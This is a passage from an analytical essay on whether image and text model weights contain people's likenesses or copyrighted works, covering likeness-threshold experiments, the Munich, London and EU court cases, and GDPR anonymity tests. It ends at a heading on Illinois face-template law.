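In an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of ten people who had become prominent in politics only after its release, such as Javier Milei, mixed with 10,000 other pictures. With 50 pictures of a person, the average likeness was 0.07. It rose to 0.16 with 100 pictures, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.36 with 700. The researchers used 0.26 as the cutoff for imitation because it was the average for politicians above the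 threshold in the original model, and they concluded that a model needs about 250 pictures of a person to imitate them.

The experiment is good evidence that adding pictures of a person produces the likeness, because the researchers controlled how many were used. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, since the scores rise gradually and 100 pictures already gave more than half of the target score. The researchers used a similarity of 0.46 as the cut-off for deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. An average over many pictures isn't directly comparable with a cut-off for a single pair, but with just over the threshold number of pictures, a typical output is probably a loose likeness that would not pass as a photograph of the person.

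The likeness can also depend on how many pictures show the person alone. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 training pictures, well above the threshold, yet the likeness was poor. She was alone in only six of them, so the model had little information about which face went with her name. Politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why their thresholds were lower.

Models seemed able to produce some people's faces from unexpectedly few training pictures. Thandiwe Newton scored 0.26 with a count of 172 pictures, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Her score was higher because the count missed another 12,177 pictures whose captions used the spelling "Thandie Newton". Anyone using a low count as evidence that a model cannot draw a person would therefore also have to search for any maiden name, nicknames and misspellings.

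Verma and colleagues assume that people rarely appear in pictures whose captions don't name them. To test this, they ran face recognition on 100,000 random training pictures. It found Abraham Lincoln in 52 of them, but only one of the captions mentioned him. They consider 51 missed pictures a low rate, but at that rate the full set of 2.3 billion would contain more than a million missed pictures of Lincoln, compared with the roughly 71,000 they counted. Either most pictures of Lincoln have captions that don't name him, or the software mistook other men for him. This may not affect the thresholds much, because a picture without a name does little to link the name to a face.

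The thresholds also apply only to ordinary training on a large collection. DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, can teach a model someone's face from three to five photographs.

### Describing a face without naming it

A developer who blocks a name or removes it from the training captions may not stop users from generating that person's face, because they may be able to describe it instead. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that described Marilyn Monroe without naming her, using phrases such as "platinum blonde", "beauty mark on cheek", "heart-shaped face" and "1950s Hollywood glamour".

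In the first round, 9 of 111 pictures were near-matches for Monroe. Fraser picked the closest ones, fine-tuned the model on them, refined the wording where necessary and generated more. The share of near-matches rose to about 60 percent and then 70 percent before falling to 53 percent in the fourth round. By then, the prompt "portrait of a woman, studio photography" was often enough to produce a face resembling Monroe's. Fraser did not train the model on any photographs of Monroe, and concludes that she was present in it "implicitly as a concept" as well as by name.

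Stable Diffusion may well hold Monroe's face, but this experiment doesn't show that it does. Although the method never gave the model her photograph, someone who knew what she looked like guided the results by choosing among pictures. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose nine pictures out of 111, so even one round of selection could in principle carry enough information to single out one person from everyone in the world. Some of the detail in the face may therefore have come from the person choosing the pictures.

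The similarity scores also don't establish whether the generated faces were Monroe's, because Fraser used ArcFace to compare them with one another, not with photographs of her. With the fine-tuned model, pictures from neutral prompts at several settings had an average similarity of 0.447, while pictures from a description of her opposite, with sharp bones and slicked black hair, averaged 0.465. These scores show that the model was drawing consistent faces. Early rounds also kept producing pictures of a different woman who fitted part of the description.

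A model can produce consistent images from associations alone, which is another reason not to treat consistency as a sign that it has stored something. In Fraser's second experiment, the made-up word "snudgeoid" produced similar-looking robots in all 16 attempts, although Fraser found no sign that such a thing had ever existed.

A more convincing test would start with the unmodified model and compare its outputs with photographs of Monroe and of lookalikes. It would then do the same for a person who was not in the training data, using an equally detailed description and the same amount of selection. If that person's likeness were as good as Monroe's, the description and selection would be enough to explain both. If Monroe's were much better, and included details that nobody had described or selected for, such as the exact shape of her nose, those details would have come from the weights.

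For now, the better explanation of Fraser's result is that the description and selection process were detailed enough to produce a lookalike. Monroe's image may still have influenced the result, because much of what the model learned about 1950s blonde glamour probably came from pictures of her and her imitators. That influence would not show that the description retrieved her own face.

### Retrieval for the four people

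The clearest case is a celebrity with thousands of photographs in the training data. Given her name, Stable Diffusion will probably produce her face, and the likeness will not depend on any one photograph. But not every model is certain to do this, as the Casey Wilson example shows, and the likeness may be poor if the celebrity nearly always appears in group photographs.

Whether a model can produce the face of a private person with one much-copied photograph depends on whether 400 copies can teach it as much as 400 different photographs. Verma and colleagues tested whether some pictures teach a model more than others by repeatedly fine-tuning on random sets of 400 pictures of the same person, and the results varied little. But random sets of that size would normally include many poses and kinds of lighting, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from 400 copies of one photograph.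 One could test this by asking the model for her in profile or in different light and comparing the results with other photographs of her. If only the original pose matched, the model would have memorized the photograph without learning much about her face. If the captions never mentioned her, as with the people in the T-shirt pictures, the model would not have learned to connect her name with her face.

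A model is very unlikely to produce a private person's face from her name if her photograph was used only once in training. One picture is far below every estimated threshold, and even people with ten or twenty pictures generally scored near 0. If she shares her name with an actress, the model will probably draw the actress. Otherwise it will draw someone who fits the name, and her friends may see a resemblance if she happens to fit it too.

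The same applies to the person with no photograph in the training data. With a detailed enough description and many attempts, a user who knows her might still get a picture that looks like her, but the user would have supplied the likeness.

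## How copyright courts have decided whether a model contains a copy

Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether familiar details in a model's output came from the user or from the weights. Anyone arguing that a model contains a person will probably borrow their reasoning, because they have ruled directly on whether weights hold training material.

Until November 2025, as Lemley and Cooper point out, courts considered the copying of works for training and the models' outputs, but paid little attention to the model itself. That month, two courts ruled on the model. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs.

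### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, prompted ChatGPT and received its members' lyrics, sometimes word for word and sometimes slightly altered. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, including the hit "Atemlos" and the Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". OpenAI answered that its models store only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, not particular texts, and that the user who writes a prompt is responsible for the output.

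GEMA's proof consisted of simple requests to ChatGPT, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and the answers it gave. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that this evidence convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data OpenAI had used. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. A request that names a song does not contain its lyrics, so the user cannot have supplied them.

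The decisive point for the court was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it". The court did not try to settle how memorization works, and said it was irrelevant whether one described the model as storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, described its weights as reflecting relationships between words. EU law also recognizes copies that people can perceive only with technical help, so it did not matter that nobody can read a lyric by looking at the weights. It also made no difference that ChatGPT picks its words by probability and does not always give the same answer.

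The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its outputs and in the model itself, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay damages. A filter on ChatGPT's answers would address only the outputs. Removing the lyrics from the trained model could be much harder, if it is anything like removing a photograph from an image generator. The judgment is not yet final because the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

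Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as an infringement, even with no physical copy in the model. The objection about possibility would be serious if the court had relied on possibility alone, but GEMA had shown that short, ordinary requests produced the lyrics. The objection about a physical copy is less persuasive, because the weights are stored physically on a company's servers, and a recording on a hard disk is also stored in a form that doesn't resemble a song.

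### Six melodies, and up to 176 attempts

The same Munich judges applied their reasoning to music on 31 July 2026. Suno sells a generator that turns text prompts into songs, and GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a style tag, and Suno's model returned the melody (Conventus Law, 2026). GEMA made no claim over the lyrics in this case, so its prompts did not contain what it accused Suno of copying. The same lyrics would fit many other melodies, even though stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats. The judges concluded that the melodies came from the model.

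Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results, having repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The judges replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model towards a particular result. Some simple arithmetic supports them. Someone who picks the best of 176 attempts adds at most

$$\log_2 176\approx 7.5\ \text{bits}$$

of information. If a tune has 30 notes and each could plausibly have been one of four, specifying it takes 60 bits, so selection cannot explain the match. The number of attempts does affect how easily an ordinary user would come across the song. For that reason the judges rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available to people at a time of their choosing, though they found that it infringed a broader right of communication to the public.

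Suno also made the file-size argument, that its weights could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The argument failed because GEMA had claimed only that the weights held six songs.

The judges also relaxed the standard of copying. In the OpenAI case they had described the lyrics as copied in full. In the Suno ruling, which the company can still appeal, they held that a copy need not be exact, and that what the model had taken from a work mattered more than how much. They compared the weights to an MP3, which discards detail that listeners would not notice, and to a kind of JPEG whose information is scattered through the file. The looser standard could help a photographer whose picture a model reproduces with slight changes.

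### What the London court was asked

Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion outside the United Kingdom, so during the trial Getty withdrew its claim that the training infringed its copyright. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies, even if someone else made them abroad. Getty therefore had to show that the model was an "infringing copy".

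According to Jewson (2025), Getty argued in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had done so in the UK. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. Its argument depended on how the weights were made rather than on what they contained.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy. But she held that to count as one, it must have contained a copy at some point, even briefly. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", so Getty lost on this point (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*).

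That sentence rests on a lack of evidence, not on an investigation. In a passage that Taylor Wessing quotes, Smith writes that there was "no evidence of any Copyright Work having been 'memorized'". She accepted that a model can memorize material, such as a watermark on a great many training images. So her finding covers only the works in the case, and nobody had shown her a copy of one. It is very weak evidence about how much Stable Diffusion has memorized, since researchers had already recovered other pictures from it.

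Smith found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks to a limited extent, because a few of the model's outputs carried Getty's watermarks. A garbled watermark on a new picture is good evidence that the model learned the watermark, but it does not show which photographs, if any, the weights hold.

The Suno ruling does not contradict the London one as directly as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) claims. In Munich, GEMA showed the court outputs that matched the songs, while Getty had no such match to offer in London. If a photographer showed an English court a near-exact copy of her own picture, produced from a short caption, she would not obviously fail Smith's test, because she would have the evidence it requires that the model contained a copy. The judges do describe learning differently. Smith contrasts stored works with learned patterns,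 while the Munich judges consider that contrast irrelevant once the model reproduces a work.

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) gave November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing. No ruling seems to have followed yet. Jewson expects a key question to be whether a model must store an actual copy to be an infringing copy. If Getty wins on that question, a model could be an infringing copy under English law even if it contains no copy of anything. A claimant in another field would therefore be misreading such a ruling if they cited it as proof that weights contain their training data.

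### The EU case about dolphins

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is considering its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article. The company relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers, and does not claim copyright in the article.

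Most of the opinion concerns chatbots that fetch an article from the web while answering a question. The text comes from the publisher's page, so the output can copy it even if the weights contain none of it. Szpunar proposes that a chatbot may repeat the article's facts, but that its answer can infringe if it recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original.

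Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying that happens during training, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and recommends that the Court decline to answer them. If the Court follows his recommendation, it will not decide whether weights can be a copy.

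The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports the Advocate General's view that EU law generally permits training on protected works under an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The press release does not mention weights. In the Suno case, the Munich judges read the exception more narrowly. They held that it does not cover works that a model has memorized, or any training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization.

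Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that a judge at the hearing asked Google whether it acknowledged the risk of memorization. Google's lawyer conceded that a statistical system cannot completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles.

### The argument that a memorizing model is a copy

No US court has decided whether weights are a copy, although more than a hundred copyright suits against AI companies are pending there. Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work simply because its developer trained it on protected works. Lemley and Cooper distinguish that claim from the narrower one that a model contains a copy of a particular work it has memorized. The *New York Times* makes the narrower claim, among others, against Microsoft and OpenAI. In its complaint, quoted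 in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, the newspaper alleges that each GPT model "embodies many unauthorized copies or derivatives" of its articles.

Cooper and Grimmelmann provide the fullest argument for that claim. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A model has memorized a training item if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific item.
2. Memorization happens during training, not when the model produces an output.
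3. US copyright law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a stable form, from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine.
4. A disk that holds the weights is a material object, and the program that runs the model is a machine that can reproduce the memorized work from it.
5. A model that has memorized a work is therefore a copy of that work.

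The conclusion applies to one work at a time. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that much of what a model learns is not memorization, so they do not claim that the model is a copy of everything it trained on. They also take no position on whether the copies infringe, because a US court may excuse copying as fair use.

One objection to finding that a model contains a copy is that people remember texts too. IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* compares training to a person reading a text in one country and reciting it in another. The recital may be a reproduction, but the person carried no copy across the border. The comparison works less well for a weights file because anyone can duplicate it, sell it and load it onto another computer, while a person's memory stays with the person.

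The first premise is easier to challenge because it does not specify how much effort "can reconstruct" allows. Cooper has since addressed this with Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients in July 2026. They predict that courts will find a copy in a text model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They don't much like this result as policy, but they think it is the most likely one under current law.

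If containment depends on ease of extraction, a weights file could become a copy when someone discovers an easier method, even though the file itself hasn't changed. Something like this may already have happened with books. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' expert could not get any version of Meta's model Llama to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books. In later research described by Authors Alliance, other text models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels produced long passages by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80 percent of a book. Fine-tuning a model takes more work than typing a prompt, and a court would have to decide whether it still counts as straightforward.

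### Matthew Sag on compression

Some claimants go further than Cooper and Grimmelmann and describe the whole model as a compressed version of its training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit over books, the authors' lawyers presented their expert's view that training resembles compressing a large file into a smaller one and losing some of its content.

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law professor Matthew Sag accepts that "compression" is accurate as computer scientists use the term, but thinks it misleads everyone else. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, by known rules, and listeners treat the result as equivalent to the original. A language model retains some texts almost verbatim and very little of others, and beyond a few generalities, nobody can predict which works it will keep. Calling all of this compression avoids the hard question of how much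 of a given work the model retains, which someone has to measure.

Sag is right about the whole-model claim, and the extraction experiments on image generators support him. His argument is weaker against the Munich rulings, because the judges applied the MP3 comparison only to six songs that GEMA had already extracted from the model. It does not count against Cooper and Grimmelmann, who also insist that memorization varies from one work to the next.

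Sag disagrees with Cooper and Grimmelmann about memorized works that a company keeps its users from seeing. They hold that the copy is in the model whatever filter surrounds it, while Sag thinks that only memorization that "finds its way into production" counts for fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he has offered to the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases, he similarly argues that the court should judge whether a use is transformative, meaning whether it serves a new purpose, by outputs under realistic conditions. This makes sense for a service like ChatGPT, where the company controls what users receive. It is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download the weights and run them without a filter.

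### From works to people

Much of this reasoning would also apply in a case about a person. A claimant could use the model's outputs to prove that the weights contain something, without access to the training data. A company could not defend itself by arguing that the weights contain only patterns or are too small to hold everybody. The court would have to check that the prompt did not already contain the disputed detail, as the lyrics in GEMA's prompts did not contain the melodies. If prompting a model with only a celebrity's name produces her face in new poses, something about her face is fixed in the weights under the Munich court's reasoning.

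But copyright protects what an author has created, such as a particular photograph, and nobody is the author of a face. A new picture of Barack Obama is not a near-exact copy of any photograph, however good the likeness. His appearance is closer to a fact, and copyright does not protect facts.

Copyright treats fictional characters differently from real people. Disney's suit against Midjourney includes recognizable pictures of Princess Elsa and Bart Simpson. US copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as the individual frames in which it appears, so a new picture of Elsa may infringe even if it copies no existing image. Technically, a model does much the same thing when it draws Elsa as when it draws a film star. But only Disney has a copyright claim, because its artists invented Elsa, while the film star is a real person whom nobody invented.

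Proving that a model contains a song also differs from proving that it contains a face. A judge can put an output beside "Atemlos" and compare the two in detail. A face has no single original to compare with, because the same person appears in many photographs and some strangers resemble her. A court would need to set a cut-off for likeness and control for lookalikes and for what a model could guess from a name. The Munich judges didn't have to consider any of this.

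GEMA's only claim about people rather than works was that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' general personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and reputation in German law, by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court dismissed this claim while upholding the copyright claims. The dismissed claim concerned false attribution, so its failure doesn't settle whether a model can contain a person, but it does show that a successful copyright claim doesn't guarantee a successful personality rights claim. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, similarly describes copyright as an unsuitable framework for deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings of people, and personality rights as a better one.

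Copyright is therefore of little use to the celebrity who appears in thousands of training photographs. Thousands of photographers and agencies hold the rights, and each would have to show that the model contains a copy of their own picture. The model's ability to draw her does not help any of them. She could bring a claim only over pictures whose copyright she owns, such as selfies.

The private person whose one photograph was used once has no better prospects. Even if she took the picture herself, she would have to show that someone can get it out of the weights, and probably nobody can. The person with no photograph in the training data cannot claim that one was copied into the weights, although someone who uploads her photograph may copy it by doing so.

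The private person's much-copied photograph is the most likely of the four to satisfy the Munich test, since a short prompt may bring back a near-exact copy. But the copyright claim normally belongs to whoever took the picture, perhaps a shop that sells T-shirts. The shop could sue without asking the woman in it. It could also license the photograph to an AI company, which would make the copy in the weights lawful under copyright law, whether or not she agreed.

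## When weights count as personal data

Data protection law gives rights to the woman in the T-shirt picture, whoever owns the copyright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recognizable photograph of her qualifies, so a company needs a legal ground to collect it for training. It is harder to decide whether the finished weights are personal data too.

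The GDPR regulates even the storage of personal data, so if the weights hold any, a company needs a legal ground to keep the file, post it for download or build a product on it. Any business that downloads the file needs one too. People can then ask what the company holds about them and, in some circumstances, have it corrected or erased. If the weights are anonymous, none of this applies to the file, although the company may still have broken the law when it gathered the pictures.

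### Two conditions, for every person

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took up the question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous and asks regulators to assess each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person whose data went into training:

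- The likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

Both conditions take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. A model that anyone can download therefore needs to withstand more attempts to obtain personal data from it than one that a few employees use. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time and available technology.

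The EDPB uses "direct extraction" to mean working from the model itself, with little or no prompting. Most experiments on Stable Diffusion used prompts, so they are relevant to the query condition. The comparison of fine-tuned weights with the originals is relevant to both conditions, since it needs the files as well as the pictures they generate. The distinction matters most for a closed service. A filter on a chatbot may stop users from obtaining a photograph, but it doesn't stop someone who gets hold of the weights from extracting it, and the EDPB wants regulators to consider that possibility too.

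The words "every person" decide many cases. If $p_i$ is the likelihood of obtaining person $i$'s data, the test looks at

$$\max_i p_i \quad\text{and not at}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores very little information per training image on average, but it produced Ann Graham Lotz's portrait when prompted with her name. A model is not anonymous if even one person's data can be recovered this way.

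The EDPB says that a model built to reproduce particular people cannot be anonymous, and gives the example of a generator fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it. The same should hold for weights fine-tuned on photographs of a colleague to draw that person, even if nobody can recover any of the photographs. A general image generator that draws film stars on request is a less clear case. The EDPB's category includes any model designed to answer with personal data from its training when a user asks about a specific person, but a developer would reply that it designed the model to draw anything.

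The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should ask how it chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tried. The EDPB warns that withstanding an attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. It also suggests asking for the ratio of training data to weights. For Stable Diffusion, this ratio gives the figure of six bits per image, which is only an average across all the pictures. A regulator who isn't persuaded by the documents can find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability, even if no one has extracted a picture. In Getty's London case, by contrast, the lack of evidence of memorized photographs counted against Getty.

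### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had taken nearly the opposite view of language models. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that these models store no personal data. On this view, a company may keep a model on its server without the GDPR applying to the file, people's data rights cover only a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

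The argument starts from the way language models break text into short fragments called tokens, so that "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is information about a Mia Müller, and the weights record only how such fragments tend to go together. The argument applies less well to Stable Diffusion, which splits captions into tokens but does not build faces from a fixed stock of fragments. It is also weak for text, because fragments can hold information together that none holds alone, just as a million pixels in the right order make a photograph of a woman. Whether the weights contain personal data depends on whether that order can be recovered, and the EDPB accepts that information can relate to someone even when its encoding hides the connection.

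The authority next argues that training turns texts into general patterns, that no key restores the whole training set, and that whatever the model writes is newly produced. All of this is also true of image generators, but a single recovered portrait is enough to give Lotz a complaint, even if the whole training set can't be restored.

It also relies on earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on things such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers. Unlike a token, these point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. A recognizable face is a much easier case, since it can be connected to somebody without a register.

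The most serious premise concerns effort. The law disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The HmbBfDI grants that fine-tuned language models sometimes reproduce training data, but says that extracting it takes expertise, money and access to the original data for checking, and may be illegal if it means overcoming technical protection. This may well be right for a private person's ordinary photograph in Stable Diffusion, but it is plainly wrong for Lotz, because the attack consisted of typing her name. Faces are also easier to check, since a friend can recognize one without the training set, although a lookalike can fool a friend. Someone who runs weights that the developer gave away has no technical protection to overcome.

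The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) has a better way to assess effort. It describes the prompt as the key to identification, and would decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. Anyone who knows a woman can use her name as a prompt, but hardly anyone will run a 50-step search for the text input that comes closest to her photograph, which requires already having the photograph.

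Hamburg's premises hold fairly well for most people in a large training set, but they don't support a rule that no model stores anybody's data.

### The French procedure, and rights against a model

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Developers should first look for warning signs, such as facial photographs, rare or duplicated items in the training data, no differential privacy, and published attacks on similar models. A generator like Stable Diffusion has all of these. Developers should then attack their own model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL's *PANAME* project is building a software library to standardize such tests.

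If an easy attack recovers some training data, the developer may stop testing and assume that the rest is equally easy to extract. This assumption is a compliance precaution and doesn't show that the weights contain everyone in the training data.

A developer whose model counts as personal data can put it inside a product that blocks users' access to the weights and alters or filters the model's outputs. If tests on the product show an insignificant likelihood of recovering personal data, using the product may fall outside the GDPR even though the model does not. This option suits a chatbot but not a model whose weights anyone can download.

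A model can also stop counting as anonymous. A developer that switched off the neurons behind Stable Diffusion's copies of training images in 2024 might have believed the pictures were gone, but researchers recovered nearly all of them the following year. The CNIL would ask the developer to consider whether such an extraction is a data breach, which the developer may have to report within 72 hours. If the developer had tested properly and nobody could have foreseen the new method, it may not be at fault, but in serious cases the CNIL may still require it to retrain or remove the model.

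Individual rights are harder to exercise. The French position, according to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, is that a developer cannot at present identify a person in the weights without additional information, though it may be able to find out whether the model has learned something about her. She would probably have to give the developer more of her data to find out, by sending her name, a photograph or the caption that went with it. The developer could then generate pictures from the name, or test whether the model reproduces the photograph.

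Retraining without her pictures would remove their influence, while cheaper methods of erasure leave some of it behind. The EDPB's test suggests that partial removal can be enough. If nobody can obtain her data from the edited weights by reasonable means, the weights are arguably anonymous as far as she is concerned, even though her photograph helped to shape them. A filter on the product wouldn't meet that test, and editing the weights doesn't change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

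### Rulings and proposals since the Opinion

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, build on that ruling. The public consultation on the draft ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

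The EDPB considers what others could do with data as well as what the company holding it could do. If a company is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for both of them. A company that posts a model online would therefore find it hard to call the model anonymous if any downloader could recover a face. A company that only runs someone else's model might argue that it can't identify anyone because it has no training set to compare outputs with, but the same rule applies to it.

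Several points in the draft also weaken Hamburg's argument about effort. Illegal methods count if there is good evidence that the prohibition doesn't stop people. A contract is not a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids extraction would not be enough. The EDPB is wary of the argument that nobody has a motive to extract the data.

Under the draft, a dataset with some identifiable people in it should also be treated as personal data throughout, unless its holder handles the parts separately. This rule is written for datasets, but the reasoning fits weights rather well. Researchers could find no single place in Stable Diffusion where a memorized photograph is stored, so a developer can't separate out Lotz's data and call the rest anonymous. This brings the whole file under the GDPR, but it doesn't mean the file holds data about everyone in the training set.

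The EU is also rewriting the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor criticized it as likely to increase legal uncertainty, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition and still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

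The same text could make the definition matter less. The campaign group noyb, a committed opponent of the change, says a new article would automatically give companies a sufficient legal ground for using personal data "in the context of AI". noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation". The text does refer to people's existing right to object. But if noyb is right about the effect, a company could concede that its weights hold personal data and keep using them, and the definition would matter mainly for access, correction and erasure.

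### What number would be "insignificant"

The EDPB gives no figure in its Opinion. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata points out that the July draft is not a technical manual either and does not specify when developers should use differential privacy. Any figure would have to depend on what an attacker obtains, since extracting someone's photograph is very different from learning only that they were in the training data.

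For recoverable copies, the figure also depends on the number of attempts. If a share $q$ of the outputs for some caption are copies, the chance of at least one copy in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The 2023 search of Stable Diffusion flagged a caption only if at least 10 of its 500 outputs matched, so $q$ was at least 2 percent. At 2 percent, someone who tries the caption 35 times has about an even chance of getting the photograph, which is not an insignificant risk. If $q$ were 1 in 100,000, the same person would almost certainly not get the photograph, but a service that received the caption a million times would produce about ten copies. A developer who reports a rate per output should therefore also report how many outputs it expects the model to generate.

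Identity retrieval is relevant to the query condition because a user who types a name and gets the right face has obtained information about a person, even if no photograph was copied. Wrong faces are harder to classify. The EDPB counts inaccurate inferences as personal data, and in one passage it asks for evidence that no output "relates" to the people in the training data. Read literally, this could include a stranger's face generated from an obscure woman's name. That picture may be false information about her, but a model trained without her photograph would have produced much the same one. Comparing it with pictures generated from similar names is a fairer test. If it resembles her no more than they do, her photograph contributed nothing that a user can obtain.

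Membership inference reveals only whether a photograph was in the training data, and the tester usually needs to have the photograph already. If the model was trained on the open web, a positive result reveals little more than that the photograph was online. If it was trained on a clinic's photographs, the result could reveal that the person pictured was a patient, and the CNIL gives a similar example involving lung cancer. The HmbBfDI correctly objects that such tests don't show that a model stores anything, but the EDPB's concern extends to what people can infer. Using the figures for reworded captions, a positive result raises the probability that a photograph was in the training data from 1 percent to about 3 percent, which could reasonably count as insignificant for an ordinary web photograph but perhaps not for a medical one.

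Differential privacy is the only one of these measures that covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Suppose an attacker who lacks the photograph has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a near-exact copy from a model that never trained on it. With $\varepsilon=8$, training on the photograph can raise that chance to at most about three in a million, plus $\delta$. At the same $\varepsilon$, an attacker who is 50 percent sure that the woman in the photograph was in the training data could become up to 99.97 percent sure. So a guarantee that offers almost no protection against membership inference can still protect strongly against recovery of a photograph, provided $\delta$ is tiny and the guarantee covers all her pictures together.

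### The test applied to the four people

The celebrity's case is the easiest to make. If prompting a model with only her name produces her face, which takes no technical effort, the model fails the query condition. She doesn't need to show that any photograph is recoverable. The result can differ between models. Given the same name, SDXL produced the right person's face, but some versions of Flux produced strangers.

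The private person with one much-copied photograph has a good case that the weights contain her personal data if a short prompt reproduces the photograph. The model need not link it to her name. The EDPB regards people as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, and her friends or someone using an image search could do that from her face. She would have difficulty finding out that the model reproduces her photograph, because she is unlikely to guess that the prompt is the name of a T-shirt.

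For the private person whose photograph was used once, both likelihoods are probably insignificant, unless the picture was unusual. The weights may still be personal data because of other people, but she would have nothing in them to see or erase. Her better claim concerns the collection of photographs. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, confirms that the GDPR applies when a developer gathers personal data from the web, regardless of what the weights later contain. She may never learn that her photograph was collected, because the developer need not notify people individually if that would take disproportionate effort.

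The EDPB's test covers only people whose data went into training, so it excludes a person with no photograph in the training data. If a user uploads a picture of that person, the GDPR can apply to the upload and the output, but neither makes the weights that person's personal data.

### Face templates under Illinois law

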